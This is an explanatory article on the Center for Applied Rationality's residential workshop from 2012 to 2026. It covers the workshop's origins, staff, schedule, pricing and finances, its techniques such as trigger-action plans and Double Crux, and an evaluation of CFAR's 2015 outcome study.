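# The Center for Applied Rationality's mainline workshop, 2012 to 2026

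## What is the workshop, who runs it and what does it cost?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a small American nonprofit, based for most of its history in Berkeley, California. It teaches "applied rationality", meaning mental habits for forming truer beliefs and reaching one's goals more reliably. Its main product is the "mainline workshop", a residential retreat of about four and a half days that any adult can apply to join. CFAR ran about sixty retreats of this length between 2012 and early 2020. It then stopped, tried again near Prague in the autumn of 2022, and restarted in California in November 2025. Since the restart it has called itself "a" Center for Applied Rationality, because its leaders no longer want to present it as the canonical place for the subject.

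The workshop came out of an online community that calls itself rationalist. The community formed in response to the Sequences, a long series of essays on how human reasoning goes wrong and what a careful thinker can do about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, published them in the late 2000s, and the community gathered on LessWrong, the forum he founded. He had also co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the danger of advanced AI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, took shape in the same years and drew on many of the same people.

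According to CFAR's *Applied Rationality Workshops*, some of CFAR's founders were "extreme fans" of the Sequences and of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and wanted to try the ideas out on people in person.

### From minicamp to nonprofit

Anna Salamon had worked for the Singularity Institute since 2008, and part of the job was training newcomers. Salamon told Louise Matsakis, in Vice's *The 'Rationality' Workshop That Teaches People to Think More Like Computers* (2016), that this took a lot of rationality training in practice, and that exercises for it came to seem worth developing in their own right. Jennifer Kahn gave a motive closer to the institute's cause in *The Happiness Code* (New York Times, January 2016). Kahn wrote, in a passage quoted in Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, that Yudkowsky found people struggling to think clearly about AI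 risk, and that Salamon volunteered in 2011 to do something about it.

The first trial was a week-long "minicamp" in Berkeley, from 28 May to 4 June 2011. The Singularity Institute paid for teaching, beds and food, and received 112 applications for just over twenty places. The plan was for sixteen three-hour sessions, with eight on rationality, five on "social effectiveness" (body language, fashion sense, social courage) and three on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). A longer boot camp followed that summer.

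Andrew Critch, then finishing a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley, taught at the 2011 workshop, which Critch's *Rationality as a social movement* counts among several events that led to CFAR. Michael "Valentine" Smith, who had a doctorate in mathematics and science education, answered Salamon's advertisement. Julia Galef, a writer and podcaster, heard of the project through friends. Salamon's *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012) lists Critch, Smith, Galef, Salamon and Yudkowsky as instructors and advertises two three-day camps and one eight-day camp for that spring and summer. According to New York magazine's *58 minutes with Julia Galef* (2021), they wanted to bring the principles of an online movement into everyday life.

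The corporation already existed. Rice and Naik date its articles of incorporation to July 2011, under the name Feynman Foundation. In conversation, people called it "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org" until May 2012, and it took its present name, the Center for Applied Rationality, that July.

### Four and a half days

Applicants first have a ten- to fifteen-minute interview, which can run to thirty minutes if they have many questions. On its FAQ page, CFAR describes the interview as a check of fit and warns off people who dislike constant company, are highly anxious or are under pressing stress. When it announced the 2025 workshops, CFAR also advised people with a history of mania, hypomania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to ask their psychiatrist first. The minimum age is eighteen, the median age is twenty-five, and a tenth of participants are over forty.

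Participants usually stay together in one large house, in shared rooms, and staff join them at meals. CFAR's sample schedule begins with registration and games at six on the evening before the first full day. In the opening session at seven, CFAR argues against the idea that a rational person resembles Mr Spock. At eight, everyone writes a "bugs list" of things in their life that they would like to fix, start or achieve. Later classes often use this list because participants need real problems to practise on.

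On a full day, breakfast is at 8:00 and the first class is at 9:00. Lunch starts at about 1:00 and lasts an hour and a half. Classes then resume until 6:20, and an evening activity after dinner ends at around 9:30. The first day has just under eight hours of scheduled sessions before dinner. CFAR also advertises "96 hours of fully immersive instruction", a figure it can only reach by counting every hour of four days, including sleep.

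Most classes last about an hour. Instructors teach the same class several times a day to different groups. There are usually three groups, so a workshop of twenty-four people has about eight in each. The groups change often so that all the participants can meet each other. Much of the practice happens in pairs. In "pair debugging", for example, two people help each other with a problem from their lists.

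The first day covers basic techniques and includes an exercise on a nearby beach. That evening, people work on projects together or take broken objects apart. The second day moves on to introspection and disagreement, with an optional evening laboratory where guests run small experiments on their own inhibitions, such as singing in public or asking a stranger for something. On the third evening, small circles of guests and staff help one another with what each considers the most important problem in their life. On the fourth day, guests mainly apply the material. The longest activity that day is "Questing", in which one guest, the "hero", works on anything they like while a "sidekick" helps as directed, in turns of about ten minutes. The stay ends with a closing session, short talks by the guests and a party, and most people leave the next morning. Guests receive a 200-page handbook and can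 have four follow-up calls with a staff member.

Salamon says the workshop lasts four and a half days because people tend to spend the first two getting used to a houseful of strangers, which leaves about two and a half for candid conversation.

Some workshops were held in places other than a house by the sea. Matsakis's article for Vice describes the experience of a friend, the research coordinator Melissa Beswick, who flew to California in the autumn of 2015 and spent five days in a cramped hostel with about three dozen others, mostly young technology workers. Beswick also began with a bugs list, and remembered people using the vocabulary of programming and AI throughout to describe their own thinking. She attended on a scholarship and, by her own account, came home with a swimming habit she had tried for years to form. Because Beswick was telling her story to a friend, it is better evidence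 of what the workshop felt like than of what it achieves, though it matches CFAR's own description quite closely.

### How many people came

Early workshops had about 25 participants. CFAR later gave the usual size as about 32, with some workshops as large as 60. Since 2025, workshops have again had about 25 participants, with about a dozen staff and volunteers. Rice and Naik count seven main workshops in 2013, nine in 2014, four in 2015 and eight in 2017. Most workshops were in the San Francisco Bay Area, but CFAR also held some in Boston, New York, Austin, Oxford, Melbourne and Prague.

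The usual total of "about sixty" covers retreats "of various kinds", in the words of the 2025 announcement, so it includes specialised programmes as well as mainline workshops. The eight workshops of 2017 already included one for MIRI's researchers and two at an advanced level. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, the fundraising post that CFAR published at the end of 2025, Salamon puts attendance at about 1,900 guests at programmes of four and a half days or longer, and adds in a footnote that people who came twice are counted twice. CFAR's *About* (2025) lists 1,317 workshop alumni, which is probably closer to the number of individuals.

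### The instructors

CFAR relied on full-time staff for its first eight years. Galef was president until the end of 2016, when Salamon moved from executive director to president and Pete Michaud became executive director. Timothy Telleen-Lawton succeeded Michaud in February 2018.

Duncan Sabien probably did the most to give the curriculum its classic form. He worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and wrote the handbook. In a talk to effective altruists, he gave his titles as curriculum director and chief operating officer. Dan Keys, who trained as a social psychologist, handled research and data analysis and appears as research associate in the press kit CFAR issued under Telleen-Lawton. Davis Kingsley joined CFAR in early 2014 and has worked in operations, finance, curriculum development and teaching.

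Kingsley and Salamon are still at CFAR, and Salamon is president again. The other current instructors on CFAR's staff page are Jack Carroll, a former director of operations; Preston Greene, a philosopher who has taught rationality at a university in Singapore; the software engineers Stephanie Payor and John Salvatier; and Divia Eden, who is also on the board. Galef, Critch and Smith have left the staff, although Salamon wrote at the end of 2025 that CFAR was considering asking Smith back.

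None of the present instructors does this for a living. CFAR's *Mission* describes about eight part-time curriculum developers, paid by the hour and working mostly remotely, who test material on one another and on volunteers, partly in weekly online sessions. Salamon gives two main reasons for the change to part-time work. The first is the health of the staff, many of whom used to work more than sixty hours a week. Salamon compares the damage to that of a touring band that is always exhausted but has to go on with the show. The second is that people whose income and sense of purpose do not depend on CFAR find it easier to ask whether it should change course or shut down. Part-time work is also cheaper. Yudkowsky had apparently recommended it years before, but Salamon did not believe him.

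### The pause and the restart

In June 2020 the instructor Adam Scholl announced that CFAR was on sabbatical because of the pandemic. There were other reasons too. CFAR now says it "declared narrative bankruptcy" after the early-2020 workshops, and Salamon describes something of an existential crisis that year over whether organisations like CFAR could do any good.

CFAR first tried to bring the workshop back in the autumn of 2022, when it ran four workshops in a village about ninety minutes from Prague. It described them on the Effective Altruism Forum as experimental, and asked people what they wanted instead of using the bugs list, which has since come back. The organisers thought a Californian series in the spring of 2023 was more likely than ever but didn't promise one, and CFAR taught nothing resembling a workshop for some time afterwards.

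The workshop's revival was fairly accidental. Kingsley (2025), in *Experimental Mini-Workshop (June 2025)*, recalls noticing that Arbor Summer Camp, an event with many unrelated programmes on one campus, was looking for sessions. Kingsley offered to teach a few classes, other instructors joined, and the classes became a small workshop. The staff enjoyed it enough to plan two full pilots, for 5–9 November 2025 in California and 21–25 January 2026 near Austin, Texas. About two thirds of the new programme is classic material.

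At the end of 2025 Salamon expected CFAR to run about four mainline workshops in 2026, counting Austin. It seems to have run fewer, one for certain and probably two. The Austin workshop did take place. When CFAR advertised its next one, for 30 September to 4 October 2026 in the Bay Area, it referred to two workshops already run "in late 2025/early 2026", which implies that it ran no others that spring. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026), posted on 3 December, mentions "other workshops we've been running recently". This suggests that the autumn workshop also went ahead, though the post doesn't name it. The post announces the next workshop for 23–27 March 2027, again in the Bay Area.

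### Prices

Guests at the 2011 minicamp paid only for their travel. For 2012, Salamon asked $650 for the three-day camps and $1,500 for the long one. She warned that these prices were not sustainable, since about five people worked full time for over a month before each camp, most of them for $3,000 a month. Two dozen guests at $650 bring in $15,600, which barely covers those wages, before the cost of food and lodging.

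CFAR then settled on $3,900, with scholarships for some, and, according to Salamon, kept that price until 2020. Many guests were effective altruists who were less reluctant to pay because they saw the fee as an expense in the service of doing good. The 2022 Prague workshops were free. The organisers said at the time that they wanted guests to feel like collaborators rather than customers. Salamon later added that CFAR had planned the workshops when money was easier to get, and that free workshops would now be imprudent.

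The workshop has had a sliding scale since it restarted. The fee ran from $2,000 to $5,000 in September 2025, and the FAQ page now lists it as $1,900 to $4,900, including room and board. People who are under 25 or earn less than $75,000 a year pay the lowest rate. Those who earn more than $175,000 pay the highest, and each dependent raises that threshold by $25,000. Everyone else pays something in between. If the fee rises in a straight line with income, a single person earning $125,000 would pay $3,400. Financial aid is available for people who cannot afford the minimum. Salamon points out that the 2012 price of $3,900 is worth roughly $5,500 in 2025 money, so even the top rate is below the old price in real terms.

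CFAR also offers refunds to dissatisfied guests, as it did before 2020. Under the 2025 terms, guests can ask for a refund if, after two weeks at home, they don't think the experience was worth the fee.

### Whether the workshop pays for itself

According to the FAQ page, the fee covers the workshop and about half of CFAR's running costs. The first pilot, however, lost about $28,400.

At the 2025 rates, twenty-five guests would bring in $125,000 if all paid the top price and $50,000 if all paid the bottom one, before any financial aid. Salamon says that a full workshop at full price would make a profit, but that smaller or more heavily subsidised ones may not. Using the November workshop as a guide, CFAR budgeted for a combined loss of about $130,600 on four workshops in 2026. Four losses the size of November's would total $113,600, so the remaining $17,000 presumably reflects having to rent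 a place in Austin. Salamon accepts such losses for now, partly because the staff develop their material by running workshops, but would like guests to cover more of the cost in the long run.

Donations have to cover the gap. Before 2020 most donations came from people worried about AI risk, but CFAR no longer asks for money on those grounds. At the end of 2025 it had about $129,000, enough for four months, and estimated that it needed about $200,000 in donations to get through 2026 comfortably. The 2026 budget included about $72,000 for administration and about $25,000 for curriculum development. Both sums are small for an organisation that once had full-time staff and an office.

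The largest single cost is a building. CFAR acquired a permanent venue in 2018, and it maintains one in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco, which it also rents to other groups. Salamon estimated that the venue would cost about $285,000 in 2026, mostly for the mortgage, utilities, upkeep and property tax, and expected about $200,000 from outside bookings. Holding its own programmes there would also save CFAR $35,000 to $65,000 in rent elsewhere. That leaves a net cost of $20,000 to $50,000 if the bookings arrive, but there had been few since 2020. Selling the venue would fund CFAR for a few years at its present budget, but Salamon does not want to sell. If the new workshops cannot cover their costs under the new approach, CFAR plans to close rather than return to the old one.

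## What does the workshop teach?

In *Participant Handbook* (2021), Sabien warns that neither the book nor the workshop is a set of simple instructions for becoming more rational, though most of the classes come with numbered steps. The handbook's online edition has seventeen full classes, and Sabien opens the main chapters by grading the evidence. The grade is "established and confirmed" for trigger-action planning, "anecdotally strong" for goal factoring, and "preliminary/tentative" for both kinds of Double Crux.

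### Trigger-action plans

A trigger-action plan (TAP) has the form "when X happens, I will do Y". It is a way to add or change an if-then rule that a person follows without thinking. According to Sabien's chapter *Trigger-Action Planning*, much of daily life already runs on such rules, such as reaching for a pocket when the phone buzzes. Sabien compares people, though they are more flexible, to a digger wasp that the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied in the nineteenth century. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of its burrow while it inspects the inside. Each time Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, forty times in a row.

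A participant chooses a goal, finds a trigger that will happen anyway, chooses an action, and rehearses the link between them. Suppose someone wants more exercise but walks straight to the elevator at work every morning. The feel of the metal door handle is a better trigger than "when I enter the building" because it is specific and hard to miss. The action is to look at the stairs. The person then closes their eyes and imagines the scene ten times, from touching the handle to looking at the stairs.

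CFAR used to recommend "take the stairs", but when it followed up with participants, it found that many had instead trained themselves to feel guilty in the elevator. A plan to glance at the stairs takes no willpower to follow and gives the person a moment to decide whether to climb them. Sabien got himself to use an expensive exercise machine by touching it each morning on his way out of the bedroom. If someone looks at the stairs every day for two weeks and never climbs them, Sabien advises them to stop adjusting the TAP and look for an inner conflict.

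CFAR took if-then plans from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who calls them "implementation intentions". Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that an ordinary goal only names the desired result, whereas an if-then plan also specifies when, where and how to act, so that the situation prompts the action. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests with 8,461 participants and found an effect size (d) of 0.65, which means the average person with a plan did better than roughly 74% of those without one. An effect size of 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The 34 studies of personal or health goals had an effect size of 0.59.

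The newest general analysis, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer's *The when and how of planning* (2025), is far larger, with 642 tests. It found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when they had an if-then form, when people cared about the goal and when they rehearsed the plan, which supports two parts of CFAR's recipe. For the 373 comparisons classed as true if-then plans, the effect was 0.43. Workshop participants write their own plans, but Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, point out that these comparisons lean towards laboratory studies in which researchers supplied the plan.

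Outside the laboratory, the benefits look smaller. Melum and Martiny-Huenger pooled twelve comparisons with 2,399 adults and found that if-then planners reported eating 0.29 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day, or about 23 grams. They also show that estimates of the effect on healthy eating shrank across successive meta-analyses, from 0.51 to 0.33 to 0.26. Correcting for unpublished negative results lowered the last estimate to 0.12. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found an effect of 0.31 across 42 studies.

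If-then plans do seem to work, but workshop participants should probably expect a smaller effect than the 0.65 that Sabien cites. Psychologists mostly tested plans whose second half was the useful act, such as buying a salad. CFAR instead prefers a smaller action, such as glancing at the stairs, based on what its own participants reported.

### Goal factoring and aversion factoring

Goal factoring means listing the goals that an action serves and then looking for a better way to achieve each. It can reveal a good reason for a habit such as never taking the stairs. Sabien illustrates the technique with two shoppers who reach for the last orange at a market. One wants to eat it and the other needs only the peel, for mulled wine, so both can have everything they want once someone asks what the orange is for.

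The person first picks an action that they do often, that takes a lot of time, money or effort, or that they find hard to explain. They accept in advance that keeping it may be the best choice. Then they list the goals it serves, including unflattering ones such as status, brainstorm other ways to reach each goal, and try to combine those into one plan. Finally, they imagine carrying out the new plan and notice anything they dread or would miss.

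CFAR uses a "button test" to check the list. The person imagines a button that would deliver every goal on the list without the action. If they hesitate to press it, they have probably left a goal off the list.

The worked example in *Goal Factoring* comes from Valentine Smith, who was also teaching students in CFAR's early days and resented the hours he spent grading. Grading gave the students feedback and motivation, showed Smith how well he was teaching, and signalled that he was caring and competent. He hesitated over the imaginary button and found two more goals. Then he listed alternatives without asking whether they were sensible, such as grading at random or making the course so hard that half the class would quit. While doing this, he noticed that ordinary grading also gave feedback too slowly. He settled on having students work on a problem in black pen for about ten minutes, then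 correct themselves in red pen against a solution on the board. After a few rounds of adjustment, this met his goals in much less time.

Ruben Bloom's *Goal Factoring* gives a shorter example, in which someone takes up tennis with a friend to replace both going to the gym and browsing Facebook. The button test matters here too, because a person who browses late at night to rest won't get that rest from tennis.

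Sabien says that goal factoring does not come from psychological research. The nearest support he offers is Daniel Kahneman's work on "narrow framing", the habit of judging each decision in isolation, which leads people to work hard to save $50 in one place and waste hundreds in another. Kahneman's work shows that the problem exists, but not that goal factoring solves it.

*Aversion Factoring* applies the same idea to things that people avoid. The person keeps the activity, splits their dislike of it into parts and deals with each part separately. Andrew Critch developed the method for his own use. He wanted to climb trees for ten minutes a day, which would give him about five hours of free exercise a month, but he kept not doing it. One part of the reluctance was danger, so he climbed low but difficult routes and practised falling. Even with crash pads under every tree he would not have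 been keen, because he also disliked turning up to lunch in dirty khakis, so he bought dark jeans. Then he noticed that he hated having sap on his hands. The sap did no harm, so he decided to change the feeling. He held his hands in mud for ten minutes, until the unpleasantness fell from three out of ten to two, and did the same with sap the next day.

CFAR doesn't want people to remove every aversion. Someone could train themselves to stand calmly beside a motorway, but they would be worse off.

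### Double Crux

In Double Crux, CFAR's best-known invention, two people who disagree look for a crux they share. A person's crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change their mind about the disputed question. Sabien described the method in the LessWrong post *Double Crux* (2017) and again in the handbook chapter of the same name.

More exactly, one person believes A and the other does not. They look for a second statement, B, on which they also disagree. The first person would give up A if B turned out to be false, and the second would accept A if B turned out to be true. They then agree that A is true if B is true and false if B is false. Sabien counts this as success even before anyone knows whether B is true, because the two now agree on what the answer depends on. B is also meant to be easier to check than A. One reader complained that A and B are then logically equivalent, so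 B cannot explain anything, but they are equivalent only for these two people, given everything else they believe.

Sabien's own example is school uniforms. Suppose a teacher thinks that pupils in middle school should wear them, and a parent disagrees.

1. They state the disagreement.
2. They make it concrete by agreeing to talk about one school, next year's rules and a definite set of clothes.
3. Each looks for cruxes alone, and they compare lists. The teacher first writes that uniforms would halve bullying. On reflection the number seems invented, but the teacher does believe that there would be less bullying if rich and poor pupils could not judge each other's clothes. The parent thinks this is wishful, yet would accept uniforms if it were true. They have found a shared crux.
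4. They test it by imagining that the answer goes against them. If the teacher pictures a good study that finds no change in bullying, and still wants uniforms, there must be another reason, and the search goes on.
5. They repeat the process until they reach something they can look up or measure, such as reported incidents at similar schools before and after a change of rules.

All this depends on both people wanting to find out who is right. In an ordinary argument, people have reason to hide their cruxes, since an opponent who knows them knows where to attack. Sabien therefore asks people to assume good faith, and defends this with an analogy about guessing the colors of marbles drawn from a bag that is 70% black and 30% white. Someone who always guesses black will be right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses black 70% of the time and white 30% of the time will be right only 58%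 of the time. Similarly, Sabien argues, if most people mean well, one makes the fewest mistakes by assuming that everyone does until there is clear evidence otherwise. But this argument gives all mistakes equal weight, and trusting a swindler can do far more harm than doubting an honest person.

The method fails when a belief rests on many small reasons. Sabien gives the example of a person with eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to support the belief. They can lose three and keep the belief, so no single finding will change their mind. Sabien advises acknowledging this and carrying on in whatever way seems useful. He also warns that an angry opponent may see a request for underlying reasons as a trap.

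Double Crux can also fail when the participants don't know the subject. A reader of the handbook chapter described rationalists who used it to debate something like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, when none of them knew any medicine. They searched their own beliefs for a testable one when they should have opened a textbook. Sabien mentions outside research only briefly, and the reader has a point that the steps direct attention inwards.

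Dan Keys thought Double Crux best suited to particular kinds of dispute, such as one between two LessWrong users over whether to revive the site or build a new one. People in that position share a goal and most of their background knowledge, and have a decision to make. Disputes about religion or politics often lack all of these. Another reader suspected that the search for cruxes does little, and that people benefit mainly from having something to do other than try to win. Sabien concedes that Double Crux has had no formal test.

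### Internal Double Crux

CFAR also taught Internal Double Crux (IDC), a version of Double Crux for one person, who writes a dialogue between two conflicting motives. It grew out of an earlier class called Propagating Urges, which taught people to extend their desire for a distant goal to the dull steps toward it.

*Internal Double Crux* uses the example of someone who wants to take up running but keeps watching Netflix. They draw two dots at the top of a page and give each side a fair name, which rules out "laze around". Starting with the side that feels more urgent, they write down one thing the other side fails to understand, perhaps that they have gained fifteen pounds. Then they switch sides and must admit some truth in that point before adding one objection, for instance that it has been a hard week. They go back and forth until the conflict dissolves or turns out to be about something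 deeper, in which case they start again with new names. Sabien suggests setting aside 30 to 90 minutes for the first few attempts.

According to the chapter's theory, contradictory desires imply a mistaken belief somewhere, so better information should reduce the conflict. This is doubtful as a general rule, because a tired person with one free hour can correctly believe both that a run would do them good and that a rest would.

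CFAR stopped teaching IDC at mainline workshops shortly before the 2020 pause. Salamon now thinks it is often harmful, and suspects it let the more articulate part of a person talk over the rest. She describes a man she calls Bob, who had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. After an IDC session with Salamon, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried, went back to the work, and burnt out again about a year later. She says she has several similar stories, and has concluded that people often used IDC to convince themselves of what they already wanted to believe.

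Sabien disagrees, saying that he taught an older, simpler version in about a dozen classes of thirty people and nobody reported such a problem to him. But Bob would not have complained straight after his session either, so a lack of complaints is only weak evidence against harm that takes a year to appear. Salamon's evidence is also weak, because it is a handful of cases with no comparison. A developer of a similar technique criticized IDC more specifically for forcing a conflict into two camps when many inner conflicts have more sides.

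### Four smaller techniques

The "inner simulator" is CFAR's name for the mind's ability to picture what will happen next. In an exercise called Murphyjitsu, participants imagine that their plan has failed and notice whether they are surprised. If they aren't, they ask what probably went wrong, change the plan to prevent it, and repeat the exercise. Someone who has agreed to meet a friend for coffee might realise that they don't have the friend's phone number.

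The psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin developed Focusing, a technique in which a person attends to a vague bodily sense that something is wrong and tries out words for it until one fits. CFAR uses it, for example, to help people work out why a task feels irrelevant.

In a resolve cycle, a participant sets a five-minute timer and tries to solve a problem outright before time runs out. CFAR asks participants not to call anything impossible until they have done this at least once.

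Hamming questions are named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues at Bell Labs what the most important problems in their field were and why they were not working on them. CFAR's participants ask themselves the same questions about their own lives and bring their answers to the small circles on the third evening.

### The new third of the programme

CFAR has kept all four of these in the revived workshop, along with TAPs, goal factoring and Double Crux. The new material is about what CFAR calls "who-ness". *More details on CFAR’s new workshops*, which CFAR published at the end of 2025, gives pride, ego, spark and authorship as other names for it and says it has no technical definition yet.

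CFAR explains the idea mostly through examples. People often gain energy when someone notices a telling detail in their work, especially one they cared about. Someone playing Go builds up hopes, worries and questions about the game, and loses something if a work call ends it halfway. CFAR thinks that describing people as bundles of beliefs and goals leaves such things out. It also thinks that a shortage of this kind of energy limits useful work more than a shortage of time or money does.

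Salamon's private model of the mind is an economy of tiny "mindlets" that form businesses to get things done. Recognition for good work keeps the businesses solvent. The model draws partly on the economist Friedrich Hayek. CFAR listed his account of how markets combine scattered knowledge among the themes of the new workshops. The model also helps explain Salamon's dislike of IDC, since a conscious argument that overrides the rest of the mind is a little like a central planner who ignores local knowledge.

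At the November 2025 workshop, John Salvatier taught a class called Pride. CFAR had announced its theme as pride in craftsmanship and how it makes good work easier. Another class, "Who-friending", drew on Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Jack Carroll taught people to look for a common pattern in situations where their reactions had been oddly strong. Preston Greene's class dealt with a well-known finding from psychology, that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Guests wrote down the easy questions they were using to judge one another, scored each other on them, and checked the scores in conversation. Of the new classes, this one has the clearest link to the older programme, because guests make a judgement and find out whether it was right.

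Questing, the exercise with a hero and a sidekick, took three and a half hours and got the best ratings of any activity in the closing survey. Many guests had felt rushed or even attacked during similar exercises that CFAR ran before 2020. This time the staff found it friendly and unhurried, and instructors led short pauses for reflection between turns. Salamon was relieved, since her main doubt about restarting had been whether CFAR could stop doing things "to" its guests. The ratings come from a single small workshop and show only that people enjoyed the exercise.

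CFAR also asked those guests who they had been at the workshop and how that differed from their usual selves. It took their coherent answers as a sign that the workshop had brought out a particular who-ness in many of them. This is weak evidence, because most people could answer such a question coherently about almost any memorable week.

### Is the content distinctive?

Much of this will be familiar to anyone who has read a book on time management or worked with a coach. TAPs come from Gollwitzer, Focusing from Gendlin, and "Who-friending" from a 1936 bestseller. IDC resembles Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that also treats the mind as a set of parts. The story of the orange is standard in negotiation training. Readers of Sabien's post likened Double Crux to an interview technique from product design and to a conflict diagram from management theory. In 2014, the Wall Street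 Journal's *More Rational Resolutions* introduced goal factoring as a technique that might help someone go to the gym every day.

CFAR names many of these sources itself, and a technique need not be new to be useful. TAPs are among the least original techniques it teaches and have the best evidence. The objection is stronger against CFAR's larger ambition to develop an art of rationality that could help with problems as hard as AI risk. Salamon concedes in *Comment reply* that CFAR made less progress on this than one might have hoped, and guesses that it met much the same obstacles as the self-help and human potential movements.

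Salamon defends the workshop by pointing to the value of learning among other people. When a reader asked why the new CFAR had not tried weekly courses, coaching or measurable experiments, she answered that "individual rationality training" was not the best description of its work. CFAR is trying to create a certain kind of social setting, where some individual training happens. She argues that people find it easier to develop a line of thought when they know others who could follow it and would notice a bad step. Around 2011, Critch spent several hours trying to teach her his techniques one to one, and she could not learn them. Then she watched him teach a class and understood them within an hour, partly because she was no longer on the spot and partly because she could see how other people adapted them.

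An organiser who has taught similar workshops elsewhere reached the related view in *retrospective on teaching rationality workshops* that people learn this material by doing it, in a setting where practice is the default. That would explain why someone might pay for a workshop when the handbook is free. The setting does not make the techniques more distinctive, though, and a house full of people practising together could also make a poor technique convincing. According to Sabien, more than half of the guests had some success with Internal Double Crux in the class where they learned it.

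## What happened to the people who attended?

Most attendees were glad they went. Around the end of 2013, CFAR reported that attendees' answers to "Are you glad you came?" averaged 9.3 out of 10. It also asked 20 randomly chosen alumni the same question 3 to 18 months after their workshops, and the 18 who replied averaged 9.6. Because only two didn't reply, this is fairly good evidence that alumni were satisfied, but it doesn't show whether the workshop changed them.

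### The 2015 study

CFAR's most serious attempt to measure change is a survey by its researcher Dan Keys. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys 2015) compared people's answers about a week before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who filled in the first survey, for workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, 135 (69%) filled in the second. Their average age was about 27. The study had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions without attending. To choose one at random, CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year, so Keys chose a larger sample instead.

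Keys gives each change as an effect size, here the average change divided by the standard deviation of the pre-workshop scores. For example, the rise of 0.24 in conscientiousness would move someone from the 50th percentile of those scores to about the 59th.

The table sorts all 24 outcomes by p-value, the probability of seeing a change at least that large if nothing had really changed. Positive numbers are improvements.

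| p-value | Outcomes and effect sizes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | Effective approaches to projects 0.45; emotions help rather than hinder 0.41; satisfaction with work 0.36; rate of acquiring useful techniques 0.34; conscientiousness 0.24 |
| Below 0.01 | Feeling less stuck 0.31; happiness 0.19; emotional stability 0.13; extraversion 0.12 |
| Below 0.05 | Motivation while working 0.24; life satisfaction 0.17; general self-efficacy (confidence in solving problems) 0.16; satisfaction with romantic life 0.15 |
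| Not significant | Efficiency at work 0.21; reasoning puzzle 0.19; satisfaction with social life 0.11; social support 0.11; agreeableness 0.09; growth mindset (belief that one can change) 0.07; income 0.05; useful conversations 0.02; openness to experience 0.01; perfectionism −0.07; hours worked −0.10 |

Before the workshop, participants said they found a new technique that worked for them every 98 days. A year later, they said they found one every 59 days. They heard about new techniques no more often than before, but they tried more of them and succeeded with 39% of them, up from 31%. They felt like doing the task in front of them for 63% of their working time, up from 56%. The gain in romantic satisfaction came mostly from people who had found a partner, since people in relationships were no happier with their relationships than before.

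Keys learned little about whether people reasoned better. He worried that people would do better on a question just because they had seen it before, so he gave each test of bias to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. That left the groups too small for a useful comparison. On three of the four tests he could not detect the bias even in the whole sample, so he could not tell whether the workshop reduced it.

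The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. The share who got this right rose from 34% before the workshop to 43% afterwards, but a difference that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. Because the workshop aims to help people form truer beliefs, this is the study's largest gap, though Keys says openly that beliefs were not its focus.

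### What else could explain the gains?

If nothing had changed, 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive on average. Keys found thirteen significant results, so chance cannot explain them all. It could explain some of the weaker ones, and the rise in self-efficacy was barely significant. A strict correction for 24 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.2%, and only the five results in the top row meet it. CFAR also dropped seven questions and added one during the study, and it does not report the answers to those.

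The 2015 study's bigger weakness is that it had no control group. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a post by a participant, compares the study's gain of 0.36 in work satisfaction with the effect of antidepressants, which it puts at about 0.3 over placebo. A reader objected that clinical trials usually have a control group, unlike the 2015 study, and that the workshop may attract people who are already trying to improve. The participant agreed. The 0.3 for antidepressants excludes the change seen in patients on a placebo, whereas CFAR's 0.36 is the whole change, whatever caused it.

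Keys discusses four ways in which the study could mislead, and his strongest answer concerns the people who dropped out. If the 61 who never replied had not changed, every effect would shrink to 69% of its size, and the effect on conscientiousness would fall from 0.24 to about 0.17. To test whether this was likely, Keys combined the measures that had improved into one overall score, on a different scale from the figures above. He then looked at the order in which people had replied, reasoning that those who needed several reminders probably resemble those who never answered. The earliest repliers had gained about three times as much as the rest, but after them the trend was nearly flat. When he extended the trend to the missing people, the overall gain fell only from 0.54 to 0.51. CFAR also kept contacting people from the two latest workshops until 42 of 48 had replied, and their average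 gain was also 0.54.

He also has a fairly good answer to the objection that attendees improved only because people mature in their twenties. In the general population, happiness, emotional stability and extraversion do not rise over those years, and conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year. The gap between the two surveys ranged from about six to eighteen months, and people with longer gaps had not gained more. That counts against steady improvement, but it does not rule out a burst of improvement that starts when someone decides to change their life and would have happened without a workshop.

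A similar problem is that people may sign up when things are going badly and then recover anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Keys points out that many guests sign up months ahead, which gives them time to recover before the first survey. His only other evidence is a poll in which five CFAR staff members, who didn't know why he was asking, rated whether guests tend to arrive at a low point (−10) or a high point (10) in their lives. The average was 0.4, and all five stressed that they were unsure. This is weak evidence. If people do come because they feel stuck, they will probably feel less stuck a year later anyway, and feeling less stuck was one of the larger changes in the study.

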